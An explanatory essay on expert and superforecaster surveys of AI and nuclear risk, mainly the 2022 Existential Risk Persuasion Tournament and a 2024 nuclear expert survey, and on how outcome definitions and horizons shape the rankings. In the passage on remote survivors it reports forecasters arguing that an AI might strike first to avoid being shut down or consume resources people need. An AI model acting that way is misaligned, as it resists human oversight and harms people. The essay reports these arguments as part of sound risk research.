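# Expert Surveys on the Near-Term Risk of AI and Nuclear Weapons, and How to Read the Disagreement

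## What is being compared when experts rank AI and nuclear risk

Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons are among the dangers researchers name most often when they ask what could kill much or all of humanity. About 12,500 nuclear warheads existed in 2023, nearly nine in ten of them Russian or American. A large nuclear exchange would kill people first through blast and fire, and then through famine if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for years. The AI danger is newer and less specific. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, describes three ways AI could lead to catastrophe: people use it to wage more destructive wars, it speeds up hazardous work in fields such as biology beyond what governments can manage, or developers lose control of a system that plans better than any human.

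Neither a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states nor a loss of control over a superhuman AI has ever happened, so researchers cannot estimate either risk from past frequencies. Instead, they ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities, a procedure called elicitation. The resulting probabilities differ by factors of thousands.

Experts' rankings differ partly because they disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. An expert can consistently say that nuclear war is the more likely disaster in the next ten years and that AI is the greater threat to human survival, because the two claims concern different events and possibly different periods. Anyone who ranks the two risks has chosen, knowingly or not, which outcome to consider, over what period, and whether to rank by probability or by where more effort should go.

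### The outcome

Survey questions about AI and nuclear war cover events ranging from those that would lead the news for a month to human extinction.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| First use or first major harm | Someone uses a nuclear weapon; or an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Anything from dozens of deaths upwards |
| Ten million dead | One war or disaster kills at least that many | About one person in 800 |
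| A tenth of humanity dead | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years | More than 800 million people |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive but permanently lose control over their future | No death toll at all |
| Extinction | Every human being dies | Everyone |

Questions about less severe outcomes suit nuclear risk better than AI risk, because the use of a nuclear weapon is a clear threshold and AI has no equivalent. In the Carnegie Endowment's pilot study, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), forecasters and subject specialists estimated the chance that a state would use a nuclear weapon and that the conflict would then escalate. For AI, question-writers have to make up a threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, used 50 deaths or $100 billion. The institute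 also asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, "global catastrophe" has no single precise definition. One well-known book sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The second death toll is about eighty times the first, so an estimate of the risk of "global catastrophe" means little unless readers know which threshold it uses.

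For the most severe outcomes, researchers often ask about existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential that people survive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow, giving the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Disempowerment by AI is a similar case. Greaves also notes that an observer living just after such a takeover could not be sure that it was permanent, and so could not be sure whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. This makes a forecast of existential catastrophe much harder to check than a forecast of ten million deaths.

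Any event that meets a higher death-toll threshold also meets the lower ones, so a person who gives extinction a higher probability than the death of at least ten million people, from the same cause and by the same date, has made a mistake. Disempowerment doesn't fit into this order because it could in principle happen with hardly any deaths. Someone can therefore consistently think that permanent loss of control to AI is more likely than an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

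The risks from nuclear war and AI also fall at different rates as the outcome being considered becomes more severe. One team of climate modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine; another team predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. Billions would survive even at the higher estimate, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to meet other threats. In his account, loss of control over a superhuman AI is the AI scenario with the most direct link to extinction, because a system indifferent to human survival might pursue its aims in ways that leave no survivors. He adds that many leading researchers consider this highly unlikely.

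An expert with one consistent set of beliefs can rank nuclear war above AI for one outcome and below it for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives nuclear war a 3% chance of killing ten million people in the next ten years and AI a 1% chance. The expert also thinks a nuclear war of that size would lead to extinction one time in 200, and an AI disaster of that size one time in five. The probability of extinction is then 0.015% from nuclear war and 0.2% from AI. By these estimates, nuclear war is three times as likely as AI to kill ten million people, but AI is about thirteen times as likely to cause extinction.

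Another problem is that adding a probability for AI catastrophe to a probability for nuclear war can count some futures twice. A nuclear exchange set off by a faulty AI warning system, for example, could be attributed to either danger. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large exercise that covered several threats, counted deaths as nuclear if they would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the weapons, which included deaths from famine after a nuclear winter. That rule doesn't prevent the same war from also counting as an AI catastrophe. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents thought AI was so entangled with every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the remaining dangers as separate and substantial.

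### The horizon

Most questions name an end date, commonly 2030, 2050 or 2100, so the period they cover shrinks as time passes. A question with a 2030 end date covered eight and a half years for someone answering in mid-2022 and four and a half for someone answering in mid-2026.

To put forecasts with different spans side by side, one can assume that the risk is the same every year. Call the yearly risk *r*. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. If *P* is the probability of disaster over the whole period, then (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 1 − *P*, and solving for *r* gives

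$$r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}$$

A forecast of 5% over 20 years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.26%, since the twentieth root of 0.95 is about 0.9974. Over five years, that comes to 1 − 0.9974⁵, or about 1.3%.

Plain division would have given 0.25% a year, which is close enough. It becomes inaccurate when the probabilities are large or the period is long, because a disaster can happen for the first time only once. In a database of published estimates, Aird (2020) accounts for this when converting many of them into yearly and century-long figures, so a risk of 0.2% a year becomes 18.14% a century, where simple multiplication would give 20%. Aird also warns that neighbouring entries often describe different outcomes, such as extinction in one row and existential catastrophe in the next, which no formula can correct.

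The assumption of a constant yearly risk needs defending, and for nuclear war the defence is fairly good. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, explains a distinction made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with time spent in it, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The world has lived with large nuclear arsenals for decades, and each further year with missiles on alert adds another year of exposure to much the same hazard.

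A constant rate of nuclear risk is at best an average over calm years and dangerous ones. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a war between great powers this decade seemed "almost unthinkable". He later observed that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war.

A subtler objection is that the formula keeps the yearly risk fixed, while forecasters learn as time passes. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the same forum, points out that someone who puts the yearly risk at 5% and then sees forty years without nuclear war should lower the estimate. The chance of nuclear war within a century is 99.4% under the formula, but 83% in the post's model of a forecaster who learns. With more realistic inputs, the chance falls from 76% to 57%.

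A simple learning model shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the forecaster's initial yearly estimate of 5% counts as much as having seen one war in twenty years. After *n* quiet years the estimate drops to 1/(20 + *n*), which is 1.7% after forty years. Multiplying the yearly chances of peace then gives 19/119, or about 16%, for the whole century. Stretching a one-year forecast over a hundred years is therefore risky. Converting a modest forecast to a shorter period does far less harm. For a forecast of 5% over twenty years, a learning model of this kind gives 1.30% for the first five years, compared with 1.27% for the coin.

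AI is where the conversion breaks down. The dangerous systems that most of these questions have in mind did not exist when the surveys began, and the hazard depends on when they arrive and what they can do. The economists' notation makes this plain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance of surviving to time *t* as

$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s\,ds}$$

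where δ is the hazard at each moment. If δ is flat, this reduces to the yearly formula above. They let a state risk depend on the level of technology that a society has reached. For a transition risk, their term for a step risk, δ rises with the speed at which technology advances, and in the pure case it falls to zero if the advance stops. One of their examples is the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

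Two people might both give AI a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe within twenty years. One expects the decisive systems within three years and places nearly all of the 5% before 2031. The other expects them in fifteen years and places almost none of it before 2031. The formula gives 1.3% for that period in both cases, which is too low for the first person by a factor of nearly four and too high for the second by a much larger factor.

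Forecasters tie the danger of AI to its capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was roughly five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, and both optimists and pessimists reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Timing also explains much of the disagreement about AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes sceptics and worried forecasters who disagreed widely about the risk by 2100 but gave similar answers when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes.

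AI risk may not come from a single step. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms pile up until society can no longer absorb a shock. Like nuclear risk, the accumulative kind would grow with exposure, but there is no reason to expect a constant rate, because the harms would mount as the systems spread. For the near term (now to about 2035), it is safer to convert nuclear forecasts to that period where necessary and to use AI forecasts only for the dates respondents had in mind.

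### Probability and priority

Someone who says AI deserves more attention than nuclear war may not be making a forecast. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale (how much harm is at stake), neglectedness (how little money and work already goes into the problem) and solvability (how much good further effort would do). Probability affects only scale. In its profile *Nuclear weapons*, the charity puts current spending on the problem at around $1 billion a year but philanthropic spending at only around $30 million, and guesses on that basis that donors are missing good opportunities. That argument would hold even if the chance of war were half what the charity believes. A person could also think nuclear war twice as likely as an AI catastrophe and still give the next grant to AI, if they thought the same money would reduce the AI risk by more.

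The ranking also depends on values. On a view that counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, extinction is vastly worse than a war that kills half of humanity, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Greaves notes that the comparison is less clear on other views in population ethics. Two people who assign the same probability to every outcome in the table could therefore rank the two dangers differently.

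In 2023 many leading technologists signed the best-known public statement on the subject, a single sentence which held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person could sign it in good faith whether they put that risk at 1% or 50%.

### Who answers

Four groups supply most of the estimates. AI researchers know the technology, and surveys recruit them in different ways. One survey gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, while *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) selected 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make forecasts every month. Nuclear specialists study arsenals, deterrence and the politics of the states that own the weapons. Existential-risk researchers study threats to humanity's survival whatever the cause, so they are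 often the only respondents who have thought at length about both dangers. However, people who consider such threats negligible seldom choose this work.

Superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy. The term comes from a forecasting competition that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they picked out the top 2% who consistently beat the rest and had them work together. These forecasters had shown that they could predict geopolitical and economic events over short periods. That record doesn't establish whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that even skilled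 forecasters are limited in predicting such events.

Headline figures for "experts" cover different groups, so the label needs checking each time. Some pool everyone the organisers recruited as an expert on any danger, while others include only domain experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of the danger in question. The difference matters because a specialist in nuclear deterrence is close to a layperson on AI.

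The public usually sees one number for a group of respondents, either the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) or the mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents). A few very high answers can pull the mean far above the median. For example, Aird recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for a question about human extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus.

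## Surveys that asked the same people about both dangers

When one group estimates the risk from AI and another estimates the risk from nuclear war, their estimates may differ more because of who was asked than because of the risks themselves. Few surveys have avoided this problem by asking the same people about both. In an early one, participants at a July 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire with their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers at three levels of severity.

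| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

These respondents thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but only a fifth as likely to cause human extinction. Their estimate for AI was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, while their estimate for nuclear war fell from 10% to 1%. Many of them apparently believed that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) that had killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest.

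Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. Their five-page report doesn't give the number of respondents. They also excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, in which case the medians are too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more inclined than most to expect one. In their advice to policymakers, several respondents called for nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's survival. Respondents disagreed about AI and other emerging technologies, with some opposing any funding and others favouring a crash programme to get the technology into the right hands.

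Twelve years later, in *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 10% from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's), about 0.1% from nuclear war, and about one in six from all causes together. His estimate for AI was a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, whereas the Oxford respondents had thought extinction five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. His nuclear figure is also a tenth of theirs, even though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Aird records Ord's warning that the numbers are not completely objective and are meant only to be the right order of magnitude.

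Ord's estimates circulated widely, although they were one philosopher's judgement across half a dozen fields. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey that asked a large group about all these long-term risks and could not find one. In 2021 Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run one themselves.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two counts, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80.) The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. They typically came from academic departments, research labs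 and think tanks, according to Clancy (2023) in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online teams to discuss the questions and revise their answers. In the third stage, they merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the fourth, the merged teams looked at one another's forecasts and had a final chance to update their own. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. The design resembles a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which people see each other's reasons, but XPT participants could win money for being persuasive.

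The survey had 59 questions. Everyone answered the ones about the main risks, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions about topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. According to Karger, the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from public annoyance to the end of humanity.

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, a review of the results on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so it would count even if a few thousand people survived on remote islands. In the nuclear questions, the Forecasting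 Research Institute avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that a nuclear attack by terrorists would count. It excluded reactor accidents, dirty bombs, weapons tests and accidental detonations, but included a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm.

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money, and most forecasters will not live to see 2100 anyway. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. To reward persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

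People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. However, Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small group who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their high scores may only show that they know each other's views.

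### Where the ranking reverses

The medians below are from the last stage of the tournament. The nuclear figures come from the institute's post on nuclear risk and the AI figures from Hadshar's. "Experts" means the domain experts on the danger in each row.

| Outcome | Danger | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
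| Catastrophe | Nuclear | 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe | AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Nuclear | 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Extinction | AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Nuclear | 88 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction | AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Nuclear | 13 nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

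The superforecasters offer the cleanest comparison, because nearly all of them answered both sets of questions. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe at every date, from fifty times as likely by 2030 to less than twice as likely by 2100. They also thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but they put AI at three times as likely as nuclear weapons by 2050 and five times by 2100. Hadshar describes the gap at the two later dates as roughly an order of magnitude, which overstates it.

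In the experts' forecasts, AI overtakes nuclear weapons sooner, and it does so for catastrophe as well as extinction. The experts rate nuclear catastrophe as almost three times as likely as AI catastrophe by 2030, but they rate AI catastrophe as more likely by 2050 and at later dates. Their median forecasts for extinction are the same for both dangers in 2030, but much higher for AI after that.

The expert rows compare forecasts from different people, a problem the tournament might have solved. The AI numbers come from 30 AI specialists and the nuclear numbers from 13 nuclear specialists. A fairer comparison pairs the AI specialists' forecasts for AI with the nuclear forecasts of 45 experts from outside the nuclear field, a group that probably includes most of the AI specialists. Their median forecasts for nuclear catastrophe were 1.4% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. On these figures,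 nuclear catastrophe is still four times as likely as AI catastrophe by 2030, and AI catastrophe is still more likely by the later dates. For nuclear extinction by 2030, 44 of the 45 gave a median of 0.01%, which puts AI ahead by one chance in ten thousand where the two risks had been tied.

Part of the reversal comes from how deadly each kind of disaster would be. Dividing a group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often it expected a catastrophe to become an extinction. The estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. For superforecasters looking to 2100, the ratio is about one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in six for AI. For the experts, it is about one in 15 for nuclear weapons and one in four for AI.

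Timing accounts for the rest. Subtracting each catastrophe median from the next one and dividing by the years between them gives an approximate pace at which the forecasters expected risk to build up, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, nuclear experts | AI, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
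| 2031 to 2050 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Both groups treated nuclear catastrophe much like a state risk, with a nearly steady hazard that eases a little after mid-century. They expected the AI hazard to jump after 2030, about thirtyfold among superforecasters and fivefold among AI experts. Much of the near-term lead for nuclear weapons therefore depends on the belief that AI would not be dangerous yet. Their timelines for AI fit that belief. Karger reports that the median AI expert expected an advanced system by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060, with "advanced" defined by the tournament's long list of capabilities.

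The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from nuclear weapons and 2% from AI. These estimates are fragile, as Karger's team found that the public gave far lower answers after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in each case, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one. Another question asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first on that question and AI second. Hadshar suggests this is because they believed nuclear risk should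 have the larger total budget but considered AI underfunded at the margin.

### Whether specialists rate their own danger higher

The XPT's forecasts of nuclear catastrophe don't support the common suspicion that people who study a danger for a living exaggerate it. Nuclear specialists put the risk by 2030 at 1%, compared with 1.4% among experts in other fields, and both groups put the risk by 2100 at 8%. For the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people by 2030, the median forecast was 4.5% among nuclear specialists, 6% among other experts and 9% among existential-risk researchers, although only four nuclear specialists answered that question.

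The extinction estimates fit the suspicion better, since the nuclear specialists' median for 2100 was 0.55% and the median for experts in other fields was 0.19%. But the existential-risk researchers gave the highest figure, 0.7%, and they had no stake in any single danger, though they had chosen to study extinction.

Some of the disagreement seems to be about the world in general rather than any one technology. In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger has suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. But general pessimism among experts can't fully explain the disagreement, because experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same risk of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards such as asteroid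 strikes, about 0.004%. For those hazards, they had a long geological record to work from.

How far apart the experts and superforecasters were on each danger depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, the institute found the widest gap on AI and the narrowest on nuclear war. For catastrophe by 2100, the two groups were about ten points apart on AI and four on nuclear weapons. But for extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' was 7.4 times, which is nearly the same ratio. Karger advises choosing the measure based on how it will be used. Someone who multiplies a disaster's probability by its harm should care about ratios, while someone who wants to bring a risk below 5% needs the absolute level.

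The experts' probability estimates were twice as high as the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe and seven times as high for extinction from nuclear weapons. The institute interprets this as a sign that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war. The forecasters' written arguments fit that interpretation. Some believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global exchange would. One team said that most of the research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but that it could not tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the models had led to the campaigning.

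Forecasters also had trouble with the historical record. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave them one or two events in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some who started from zero used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have not happened in *n* trials, which puts the chance per trial at probably below 3/*n*. With 77 years, that gives a ceiling of about 4% a year, which is far too high to settle disagreements between people whose estimates are closer to 0.1%.

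The sceptics' best argument that nuclear weapons would not cause extinction was also one of their best about AI. They pointed out that no one would aim a missile at the people living on Pacific islands or Arctic tundra, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Forecasters who were worried about AI replied that a system might strike first to avoid being shut down, or might use up the resources people need to live, and that it would have to succeed only once. This argument about remote survivors is weaker for AI because an AI, unlike a missile, could search for them. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be why participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any danger.

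### Four months of debate

The organisers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' judgement would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but their report on the tournament, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". The clearest movement was on extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6% when they forecast alone to 3% by the final stage, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger and colleagues are wary of reading much into even this change. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent of each other, which they were not, and events in the news may have moved people as much as their teammates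 did.

He followed the debates as they happened and found the quality uneven. In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the two made no progress after that. In other exchanges, one person pointed out an overlooked fact and the other revised their forecast.

Karger and colleagues argued in 2025 that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had revised their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. They found it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested in their lifetimes. As support, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the distant future.

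The first of these observations does not necessarily show bias. An unbiased person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s will make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second observation is harder to explain away, because the participants' beliefs about each other could be checked against their actual answers.

Some participants blamed the format. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply. A better format would likely have changed forecasts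 more, but the format was probably not the main reason for the stalemate, since a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute in which 22 people concentrated on AI still left the concerned side at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

### What has changed since October 2022

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year, reports put the cost of training OpenAI's later model GPT-4 at $63 million. The median superforecaster had expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by 2024, and the median AI expert about $65 million. Although the AI experts came closer on this question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across 38 questions that had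 resolved by mid-2025.

A fairly small update to the superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe by 2100, from 2.13% to just over 4%, would put AI above nuclear weapons in their ranking. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus estimates of AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023. A rise by the same factor would take the superforecasters' median to about 5%. Their ranking for 2030 is much more secure, because their AI figure would have to grow fiftyfold to overtake the nuclear one.

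It is doubtful that they would have revised so far. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most kept their old views. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers also asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI experts who replied, it rose from 2% to 6%. So the arrival of far more capable AI matters a good deal to both groups, but by itself it would leave most of their disagreement in place.

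The nuclear forecasts also reflect when participants made them, in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The scenario they mentioned most often was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat there or a threat to Vladimir Putin's rule. They disagreed about whether the moment was unusually dangerous or people were giving too much weight to the latest news.

### Who took part

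Two analysts sorted the experts by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The standard for counting as an AI expert may not have been high. McCluskey, who could see only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met.

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. These figures come from passages of the full report that readers quoted beneath the institute's announcement. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This left the remaining superforecasters with fewer specialists to argue with, and the experts who stayed may have been more devoted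 to the subject than those who left.

Recruitment could have biased the forecasts in either direction. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise was not worth their time. He warns against taking the midpoint between the two groups' forecasts, because the truth may not lie between them and there is hardly any research on how well people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

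The nuclear side is the weakest part of the sample for a comparison with AI. Each nuclear expert figure in the table is the median of 13 answers, which is the seventh in order of size and so a single specialist's opinion. Two or three different recruits could have shifted it noticeably. Only one nuclear specialist forecast the total number of warheads in the world.

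## What nuclear specialists forecast

Two years after the tournament, some of the same researchers put nuclear questions to a much larger group of specialists. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a programme that works on nuclear risk. They asked for the probability that by 2045, a century after Hiroshima, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The death toll in the tournament's definition of a catastrophe was about eighty times higher.

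The researchers emailed 514 specialists and asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 239 who registered, 171 qualified and 110 finished the first questionnaire.

| Group | Median, by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Yearly risk implied by the median |
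|---|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The last column gives the annual risk, assuming it is the same every year from spring 2024, when people answered, to the start of 2045. It is one in 400 for the median expert and one in 2,000 for the median superforecaster. At those rates, the risk from now to the end of 2035 is about 2.2% for the expert and 0.4% for the superforecaster.

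The experts disagreed with each other more than with the superforecasters. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Neither age nor years in the field explained the difference. Reciprocal scores, which Williams and colleagues also used, gave mixed results. Experts who best predicted the expert median for a catastrophe gave low estimates themselves, while those who best predicted their peers' answers about shorter-term events gave high ones.

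Even the medians are rough. The tournament's superforecasters implied a yearly risk of 0.05% to 0.06% for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is no lower than the 2024 group's figure for a disaster one-eightieth the size, even though a larger disaster should be less likely. The two samples were different and answered at different times, but the mismatch suggests that medians this small could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

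### Where a war might start

If a nuclear catastrophe happened, the respondents thought the most likely cause would be a conflict between Russia and NATO. They spread the remaining probability fairly evenly across the Korean peninsula, China and the United States, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Experts who chose to answer questions on Korea gave it a median 28% chance of being the cause, compared with 20% among the other experts. Korea was the only region where the difference between specialists and other experts was statistically significant.

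The researchers then asked how likely various events were before 2030, and how each would change the person's forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
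| India and Pakistan fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Russia and the US fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| A state deliberately detonates a weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| A state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |

The median forecast in both groups did not change when participants considered an accidental explosion that no leader had ordered. About 15% of participants would have lowered their forecasts because they thought an accident might frighten governments into acting.

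These answers give a rough idea of how often respondents expected a first use to escalate severely. Multiplying the experts' 5% by four gives 20%, so an expert with the median answers would expect about one in five deliberate detonations to be followed by ten million deaths by 2045. For superforecasters, the figure is about one in fifteen.

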